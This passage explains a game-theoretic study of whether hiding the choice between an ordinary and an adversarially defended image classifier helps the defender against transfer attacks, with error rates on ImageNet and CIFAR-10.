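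$$58.16q+30.01(1-q)=34.84q+36.41(1-q)$$

which gives q = 21.5% and an error rate of 36.07%. Secrecy is therefore worth 0.34 percentage points. On CIFAR-10 it is worth nothing for this attack, because a defended victim does better whichever surrogate the attacker uses.

Across nine attacks and two datasets, revealing the choice hurt the defender in 11 of 18 cases, by 0.02 to 1.04 points. When the attacker could also choose among the nine attacks, revealing it hurt the defender by 0.18 points on ImageNet and made no difference on CIFAR-10. Fenaux and colleagues conclude that transparency can be at odds with security, but these losses are tiny compared with the benefit of defending the model. In the ImageNet example, switching from an ordinary to a defended model reduced the error rate by more than 21 points when the attacker knew the choice in both cases.

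Transparency also hurts the defender because the game allows a transparent defender to commit only to one kind of victim. In a zero-sum game, a defender could publish the 21.5% probability without losing anything, as long as it kept secret which model it used for each picture.

The game covers only untargeted attacks on images and a choice between two broad kinds of model. Revealing the particular defence or the architecture might hurt the defender more, since attackers could then match the surrogate more closely. The payoffs also exclude unattacked images, on which ordinary models are more accurate, so the calculated probabilities are not a recommendation for how often to deploy a defended model.
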